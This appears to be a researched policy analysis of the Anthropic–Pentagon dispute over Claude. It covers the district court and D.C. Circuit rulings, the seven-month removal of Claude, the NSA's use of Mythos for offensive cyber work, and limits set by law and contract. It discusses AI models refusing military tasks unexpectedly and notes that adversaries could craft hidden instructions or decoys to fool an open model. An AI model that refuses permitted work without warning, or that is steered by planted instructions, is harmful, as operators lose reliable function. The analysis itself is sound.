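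The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon had acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. She also found it significant that Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and that the government was discussing the new Mythos model with the company.

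Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February complicates this reasoning because it suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing. But Anthropic's refusal of a contract term gave the government a reason to stop buying Claude for the Pentagon, but no obvious reason to forbid a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic or to remove Claude from the agency that regulates housing finance.

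Lin's second ground was due process. The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before it damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for federal work. It can act first in an emergency, but Lin found no sign of one. Hegseth's demand that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months also makes an emergency harder to believe, although a department may need time to replace a product it considers dangerous. A hearing might have changed the result, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to its models after delivering them.

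Third, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary just because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with the company he was assessing. He said his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

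The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Her judgment therefore doesn't help determine whether Claude was good enough for the Pentagon's work. If Hegseth had cancelled the contract because he preferred Grok, Anthropic would have had little to complain about, even if Grok were the worse model.

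### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Three appeals judges in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, heard the case about section 4713. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under that section while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

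On 25 September the judges ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Rao. Anthropic had argued that section 4713, like the older law, was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that a supplier can pose a supply chain risk without any hostile intent.

The majority's argument depended on the verbs in the definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, quotes how the majority read the two most important ones. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and neither meaning refers to a motive.

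Applied to Claude, the argument is roughly that Anthropic arranges how the product works by training the model to decline certain tasks, and that the user loses a function when Claude declines one. The risk of this happening to a military user is then a supply chain risk, even if Anthropic has been completely open about it. The majority wrote that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

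The majority cited evidence supporting the Pentagon's concern. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. For example, it blocks Claude from helping to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. These restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as it needed.

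Lin had considered similar evidence and found it unpersuasive. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had not objected to the overseas operation. But Lin was deciding whether the evidence suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and it plainly did not. Katsas and Rao needed only reasonable support for the view that Claude might decline a request, and courts defer heavily to the government on national security.

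That narrower worry is a real question about reliability. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Pentagon could measure the risk by giving Claude Gov a few thousand realistic requests and counting the refusals. Lin's account of the record doesn't include such a count.

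The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that the Pentagon had provided due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair chance to contest the decision.

### Henderson's dissent

In her dissent, as quoted by CCIA, Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading of the law, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

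According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. That is the majority's position and contradicts her own words, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Each side has some support in the text. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier law, and that it used "maliciously" for only one item in the list. People can also extract data for innocent reasons. But a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it. After "sabotage", most readers would expect "otherwise manipulate" to mean something underhand.

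The majority's dictionary meaning is also broad. It covers an engineer designing any product, who skillfully arranges how it works, and any software licence that limits the number of users, which declines to allow a function. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The law also requires an agency to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, so an ordinary licence doesn't automatically lead to a ban. But if courts defer to the Pentagon on that finding as well, this safeguard depends mostly on the Pentagon's restraint.

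### How both rulings can stand

Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed different orders under different laws, and neither court can overrule the other. The results fit together as follows.

| Government action | Result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Lin barred most of the agencies she had before her from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful |
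| Designation under section 3252 | Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion from Pentagon contracts under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but it cannot use section 3252 to do so or punish a contractor for using Claude elsewhere.

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Both considered why the government turned against Anthropic in the same few days, and Lin attributed it to the company's speech while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal to sign. What each court had to review can explain some of the difference. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal exclusion limited to Pentagon work, and the contract dispute is a plausible motive for that. Lin also had to account for two angry posts and a ban across the whole government. The refusal may have led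 to the exclusion, and the publicity may have made the rest of the response so broad.

The rulings have different implications for other suppliers. Lin's ruling means that a lab that openly limits the use of its model may lose the Pentagon's business but is not a saboteur for setting those limits. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the same lab can be a supply chain risk if its limits might stop the model from doing what the military wants, even if the lab has good reasons for them.

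That matters for safety as well as for business. A lab might discover that its model often confuses ambulances with military trucks, and train it to decline to tell them apart until the fault is fixed. Safety engineers would normally welcome such a precaution, but the majority's reading would allow the Pentagon to treat it as manipulation if the other conditions were met. The Pentagon might have good reason to want the refusal removed, for example if its own tests showed that the model had improved. But a lab that fears a designation has less reason to add the precaution.

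OpenAI may be more exposed to this reading than Anthropic was, because it says it runs its own filters on its classified service. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and does not appear to want to exclude the company. But if the two had a dispute, officials could cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling to object to those filters.

### Trade groups, retired officers and the government's supporters

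Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government, which shows how widely the case worried people outside the company. One brief came from former heads of the military services and retired senior officers, another from former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a security think tank, and a third from employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's direct competitors. Their support makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the military and Silicon Valley.

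Four technology trade associations, including CCIA, were mainly concerned about their members. Their brief, which Lin quoted, described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis" for companies that had used Claude to build products for the government. A contractor might not know whether it had to rewrite software that Claude had helped write. The associations also feared that the Pentagon could treat their members as it had treated Anthropic, without findings or a hearing.

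After the September ruling, CCIA argued that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers during contract talks. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping their licence terms, but the concern is reasonable. A company that refuses the Pentagon's terms now risks being excluded from other contractors' projects as well as losing its own contract.

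The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had argued that a military supplier should not hold a "private veto" over lawful operations. After Lin's judgment, Thayer agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he objected that she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

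Katsas and Rao accepted much the same point a month later. It is a good reason to keep a supplier out of a system on which lives depend, but it doesn't show why the government needed more than its ordinary power to end a contract. The government told Lin that ending its own contracts would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that the usual procurement rules already appeared to cover it.

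### The petition for rehearing and the Ninth Circuit appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that section 4713 requires, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment.

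Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit likely, although full courts rarely rehear cases. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. That is a small sample for a forecast, but it shows that the full court is willing to step in. The rehearing petition appeared to be undecided when the article came out on 20 November.

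On 2 April, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would normally have to appeal against that judgment to overturn it. If the Ninth Circuit then upheld Lin's First Amendment findings and the D.C. Circuit's ruling survived, two appeals courts would have given conflicting accounts of why the government acted, making a Supreme Court hearing more likely.

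## Removing Claude, and the argument over reliance on commercial AI

The Pentagon began removing Claude in March 2026, months before either court reached a final decision, and said in October that it had finished. Claude was in use in the war with Iran when the removal began, so the Pentagon had to replace it without interrupting operations. The length of the removal is the best public evidence of how much the military depended on one commercial model.

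### The 180-day order

When Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work. He wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the formal order in a memo on 6 March. It set a 180-day limit, which ran out on 2 September.

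CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Claude was not necessarily running in all of them. Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", and the requesting unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

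The removal started slowly. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some staff were stalling because they expected the two sides to settle. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

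On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He said the work in Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, had given the same 90 per cent figure two weeks earlier. The figure was probably a rough estimate both times, though it's possible that the Pentagon moved almost nothing in those two weeks. Michael didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If he was counting systems, the last tenth could have included some of the busiest.

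The BBC's sources contradicted him on Maven, saying Claude was still in the software around the start of October. The Pentagon then said its use of Anthropic's products had ended. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarised the BBC's report of 5 October and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be partly right. Palantir may have replaced Claude in Maven's main functions by the summer while some commands still used it in their own tools. The Pentagon has not published an inventory that would confirm whether this happened. It says the removal took about seven months and finished roughly a month late.

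### What it takes to replace a model

Installing a different model is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the work is in dealing with everything people have built around the old model.

That includes the prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a task. People adjust these by trial and error until one model gives good results, and another model may respond differently to the same words. For example, an instruction to list "likely" missile launchers might produce ten launchers from one model and 40 from another. Software that reads the answers may also fail if the new model formats them differently.

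Maven had many connections to Claude. According to Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

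The new arrangement then needs approval for classified networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael is right about Maven, the Pentagon did it in well under half that time.

The difference has several possible explanations. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or may have had more complicated replacements in mind. Some of the new models already had approval for classified data through cloud providers. The Pentagon may also have skipped steps, since Hegseth's January strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Completing the same tests in a third of the time would be impressive, but if the Pentagon saved that time by running fewer tests, there is less reason to trust the replacement. The Pentagon has not disclosed which tests it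 ran.

Finally, people have to learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, the analyst who welcomed the Pentagon's agreements with several suppliers, worried in March about a temporary rise in automation bias. Users who had learned to catch Claude's usual mistakes would face different ones, and the heaviest users would be the most exposed.

A switch can therefore cause harm even if the new model is better. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets a day, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 18 of the errors. The replacement model makes only ten errors a day, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the reviewers catch half. Until the reviewers adapt, five wrong targets get through each day instead of two.

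The Pentagon does not appear to have published a total cost for the removal, and the available evidence is anecdotal. Saunders called the cost "substantial" and pointed to lost productivity. An official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Contractors had to find out where they used Anthropic's products and report it to the Pentagon.

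The phase-out also did not test the hardest case, which is having to stop using Claude suddenly. Claude kept working throughout because Anthropic could not switch off a delivered copy and had offered to help with the handover. If testers had found a dangerous fault in Claude during a campaign, the Pentagon might have had to stop using it that day and fall back on the spreadsheets, because no replacement was ready.

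### How good are the replacements?

Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model" before its dispute with Anthropic began, because any lab can fall behind and the best model may change from month to month. The Pentagon now buys from several labs, excluding Anthropic. Stanley had described the same plan in March.

Michael said the change had "been great". According to Vincent, he told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no accuracy figures, and neither speed nor popularity is a good substitute for them. A fast model helps an officer with little time only if its answers are right often enough.

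The comparison with Claude may also have been unfair. Michael was talking about newer versions of ChatGPT, while Maven presumably had an old version of Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to install a new release of a product it was removing. A current Claude might have done better or worse.

Earlier comments from others conflict with Michael's. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. In February a senior administration official said competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). These comments don't refute what Michael said in September, because they are also anecdotes and the labs have since released new models.

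The Pentagon was in a good position to find out whether the replacements are as reliable as Claude. For some months it had Claude and its possible successors at the same time, so it could have given each model the same few thousand requests and had analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It may have done this, since it was testing the candidates in June. But neither Michael nor Stanley cited a result, so the public evidence that the replacements are as reliable is one official's summary of what users like.

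### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While most of the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies was reportedly starting to use a more powerful Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it because it was unusually good at hacking. A model that can find software flaws and write programs to exploit them can help attackers break in, but it can also help the software's owners fix the flaws first.

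Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 selected organisations early access so they could secure their own systems. Anthropic named 12 of them. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much Mythos helped in finding them.

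One of the unnamed organisations was the NSA, according to a source quoted by Axios on 19 April. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Another source said use of Mythos was also spreading elsewhere in the department. At the time, the department's lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

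The NSA first tested its own systems and then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's. It later began exploring offensive operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Clause Mythos for offensive cyber operations* reported that Anthropic had placed a few engineers inside the agency to help adapt Mythos. None of this would obviously break Anthropic's two restrictions, and the company's policy for Pentagon users already permitted offensive cyber operations.

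The NSA was sensible to start with its own systems. An engineer can confirm a suspected flaw by trying it on a test copy of the software, and a false alarm wastes only some time. An attack on a foreign network is harder to test beforehand and may spread to a hospital or power station that was not a target. The NSA therefore needs much stronger evidence to use Mythos for attacks than for finding flaws in its own systems, but it has not published any evaluation of the model for either use.

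The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarised a New York Times report on why the agency wanted Anthropic's Mythos model in particular. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the current models from OpenAI and other labs on their classified networks, but Mythos also ran on older chips. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement.

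The reported shortage of alternatives resembles the condition for an exemption in Davies' memo, but it isn't publicly known whether she granted one. The arrangement also didn't mean that the government had changed its mind about Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as still divided over the company in September.

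The Pentagon could argue that there is no contradiction, because the harm from a supplier's limits depends on the task. If Mythos refuses to examine a piece of code, an analyst can try another tool, but a refusal during a missile attack might get people killed. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about refusals, but a poor one to the fear that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a new model, since an agency that expected sabotage would hardly invite the company's engineers inside.

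The contract, which the two sides were still finalising, reportedly bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" language. If the final version kept those terms, the NSA accepted a limit on surveillance much like the one the Pentagon had refused in February. The NSA is also the agency where such a limit matters most. Anthropic could insist on the limit probably because it had a product the agency could not get elsewhere.

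### The request to pause cryptography research

By December the government depended on the labs for knowledge as well as products. While separately testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. In its joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described the weaknesses as part of the underlying mathematics, so users have to move to different methods rather than simply update their software.

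The labs reported the weaknesses to the government, which issued two different warnings on 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The warnings are compatible if the weaknesses are serious but few people can exploit them yet. A threat also doesn't have to be immediate to matter, because an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

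The New York Times then reported, in a story summarised by Digg, that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs announced no pause in their statement of 5 December. They said they had worked out with officials how much to reveal and when. They now limit who can see the findings and are keeping their methods secret. Both plan to move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

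A pause is attractive because replacing encryption across the government will take years, and in the meantime every new result is something a spy could steal or a careless employee could leak. The NSA would also know better than a commercial lab which military systems depend on a given method.

But a pause only helps if nobody else makes the same discovery. The labs pointed out that labs outside America are also doing research, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, similarly supported careful disclosure but opposed a slowdown in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Security executives had also complained about an earlier restriction, when Anthropic suspended some of its models in June. More than 100 of them told the administration that its ban had taken the best models away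 from defenders, in a letter quoted by Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

The NSA also has mixed interests, because a weakness that endangers American secrets may help it read foreign ones. Its advice may still be right, but those mixed interests are a reason for someone outside the agency to review a request to keep research secret. The labs have mixed interests too, since they could lose a lead over competitors during a pause.

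### Why the Pentagon buys from the labs anyway

The main argument for relying on commercial labs is that they have the best models. If a second-rate model controlled by the government makes twice as many mistakes, that control doesn't help the people harmed by them. Much of the resistance to removing Claude came from staff who thought the alternatives were worse.

Private customers also pay for almost all of the models' development, and the Pentagon gets a new version every few months. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported for the company in February 2026.

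The Pentagon accounts for such a small share of the labs' revenue that it has little influence as a customer. A shipbuilder that sells only warships has to accept the navy's terms, but a lab can lose 1 per cent of its revenue and carry on. Cancelling the contract was therefore a weak threat, which may be partly why Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's contractors.

Some critics of this reliance worry about the supplier's power over the military, and others about the military's power over the supplier.

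Hegseth belongs to the first group, and the phase-out partly supports his view. It took seven months, and people had to rebuild software and go back to spreadsheets, so the Pentagon was clearly locked in to some degree. But it completed the phase-out during a war, and nobody has publicly linked a failed operation to the change, so the dependence apparently wasn't crippling.

The second group worries that the Pentagon will use its power to make labs drop their limits. In *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, Vincent (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned in October that the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon would "threaten all defense contractors". By February OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to remove their safeguards for use on the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios.

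The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that a lab can make the government respect the limits in a contract only by walking away. OpenAI's control over its own filters may give it a second way. But few labs will walk away if doing so leads to a designation that other contractors have to respect. The Pentagon, though, sees a supplier's freedom to leave as the operational risk it wants to remove. No contract can fully satisfy both sides, because a limit gives the lab little protection unless the lab can enforce it, which would give the lab some power over operations.

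Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Michael has suggested the free market and talks with industry can deal with any harms. Competition should help with harms that the customer notices, such as slow or inaccurate answers, but it will help less with mass surveillance or a wrongly chosen target, because the people harmed are not the ones buying the model.

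### Four ways to depend less on one lab

The Pentagon has chosen to buy from several suppliers, but it has at least three other options, each of which reduces a different part of its dependence on commercial AI.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One lab leaving, refusing or falling behind | Separate testing, prompts, training and computing for each model |
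| Open-weight models | A supplier withdrawing the model or changing its terms | Often weaker performance, and enemies can study the same model |
| Government-held copies | Losing access to a model already in use | A price for the rights, tight security, and a copy that goes out of date |
| Government-built models | Commercial control at every stage | The whole cost of chips, staff and research |

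Suppose the Pentagon uses three labs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If those chances are independent, the Pentagon would lose all three only about once in 1,000 years. But the models in Maven all run inside Palantir's software. If that software had even a 2 per cent annual chance of becoming unavailable, the Pentagon would lose every model in Maven about once in 50 years, however many labs it had signed. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore be growing more dependent on Palantir as it becomes less dependent on any one lab.

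A second model is also useful only if it is ready for the same task. Three labs that each release a model every three months would give the Pentagon 12 models a year to test instead of four. Once analysts have agreed on the right answers to 3,000 test cases, they can mark every new model against them. But for each model, they would have to repeat the attempts to deceive it and measure again how many of its errors reviewers catch. Each model also uses chips on classified networks, where chips are reportedly scarce. A command could check whether its backup model works by switching to it for a week every few months, which would also keep staff familiar with both models.

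A less obvious drawback of competition between suppliers is that it makes it harder for a lab to enforce limits it adopts on its own, including those based on real evidence that its model isn't reliable enough. When only one lab can do a job, it can insist on limits, as Anthropic reportedly did with the NSA. If three labs can do it, the Pentagon gains more control because it can choose the one with the fewest limits.

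Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. No supplier can then withdraw the model, and the Pentagon can retrain it for military work.

However, closed models consistently outperformed open ones in the *WARBENCH* tests of military decisions, and some of the strongest open models come from China. An enemy can also download the same open model the Pentagon uses and spend months working out which decoys or hidden instructions fool it. Retraining might remove some of these weaknesses, but probably not all. The Pentagon would have to do the safety testing that a lab normally does, and repeat it after each round of retraining.

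**Government-held copies.** The Pentagon could buy a permanent right to keep and use a copy of a closed model. In practice, it already had something close to this with Claude, since Anthropic could not access or disable a copy once it was delivered. But the Pentagon lacked the right to use the copy as it wished, and a supply of new versions.

The first problem is a matter of price and negotiation. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tension between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and permitted uses. A lab's weights are its most valuable asset, so it would charge a great deal for a copy that the government could alter, and would worry about theft. Buying an existing copy can't solve the second problem, because a model bought in March may be well behind its competitors by December. For a narrow task, though, a stable, thoroughly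 tested model can still be the better choice.

The most complete solution to reliance on commercial AI is for the government to train its own models. It would decide what they refuse and see all the test results, and no supplier could withdraw. It would also take on the costs that private customers now cover. If the intelligence agencies lack enough new chips even to run the latest commercial models, they are far from being able to train one, which takes much more computing power. The government would also have to hire researchers whom the labs pay extremely well.

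Smaller models for single tasks are more realistic. A model that only matches vehicles in drone images needs far less computing than Claude, and the Pentagon could test it against a much shorter list of possible inputs. But it could not summarise 200 intelligence reports or write software, the kinds of work that made Claude hard to replace.

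## Congress and the White House: limits set by law instead of by contract

Somebody has to decide what the military may not do with a model, whoever supplies it. The labs and the Pentagon have mostly argued over this in contract talks. The president or Congress could instead set a public rule that applies to every supplier, and to the government itself if it builds its own models. A president can issue such a rule quickly, but the next president can withdraw it just as quickly. An act of Congress takes longer to pass but stays in force until Congress changes it.

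### The 2024 list of forbidden uses

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published with it, barred national security agencies from using AI for certain listed purposes, whichever model they chose.

Several of the bans protected civil liberties. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Two others concerned war. Agencies had to keep a human involved in "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing for that purpose and oversight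 by trained staff.

The rule on casualty estimates was in effect a readiness standard, because it allowed the use once there was evidence that the system worked. It also covered a kind of decision support, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover most decision support. The framework left weapons themselves to the directive.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they met certain conditions. It included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics for military action. Before any such use, an agency had to weigh the system's benefits against the ways it might fail, train its operators, guard against automation bias and test it in a realistic context. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked, the agency was not supposed to use it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these conditions for up to a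 year at a time, and the Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers annually.

The framework set no maximum error rate, and it required an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". Its limit on surveillance was narrower than the one Anthropic wanted. The first ban would probably not have stopped an agency from using purchased data to profile every adult in the country, because the agency would not be singling out anyone for exercising a right.

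### What President Trump's memorandum kept

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It did not name the framework, but officials had written the framework to carry out section 4.2 of Biden's memorandum. The framework and its list of forbidden uses therefore almost certainly lapsed too, after just over 19 months.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement "pays lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. Horowitz, who served under Biden, saw more continuity than change, noting in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo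 Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that both presidents held commanders responsible for how they use AI.

Horowitz is right about the general aims, since the White House still requires testing and accountability, but the new public text is less detailed. In 2025 an officer who wanted a model to estimate casualties could look up the conditions, whereas the new text has only a general duty to test. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The memorandum also ordered a governance policy and a classified annex by 3 September, so some of the missing detail may be in rules the public cannot read.

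The new memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Read strictly, that could forbid the filters OpenAI says it runs on its classified service, since a filter prevents some uses. Under the fact sheet's milder version, a company may not disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval, so OpenAI could keep its filters if the Pentagon had approved them.

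Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum. A lab that keeps insisting on limits could fit that description. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and urgent operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

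### What Congress has already enacted

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, which makes it one of the few dependable ways to get AI rules into law. President Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, after votes of 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to Holland & Knight (2025). In *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Four of them directly concern whether models are ready and who checks them.

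| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Write a standard framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major AI systems | 1 June 2027 for the framework, 1 January 2028 for the assessments |
| 1513 | Set cyber and physical security rules for AI contractors, covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 |
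| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why | Within 30 days of each waiver |

None of these sections forbids a particular use of AI. Section 1533 comes closest to addressing readiness, because its framework must include performance standards and testing procedures, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use. But Congress left the Pentagon to set the standards. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, which would include GenAI.mil but could leave out a model that 50 planners use to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a small group may have the most powerful system and the most dangerous task.

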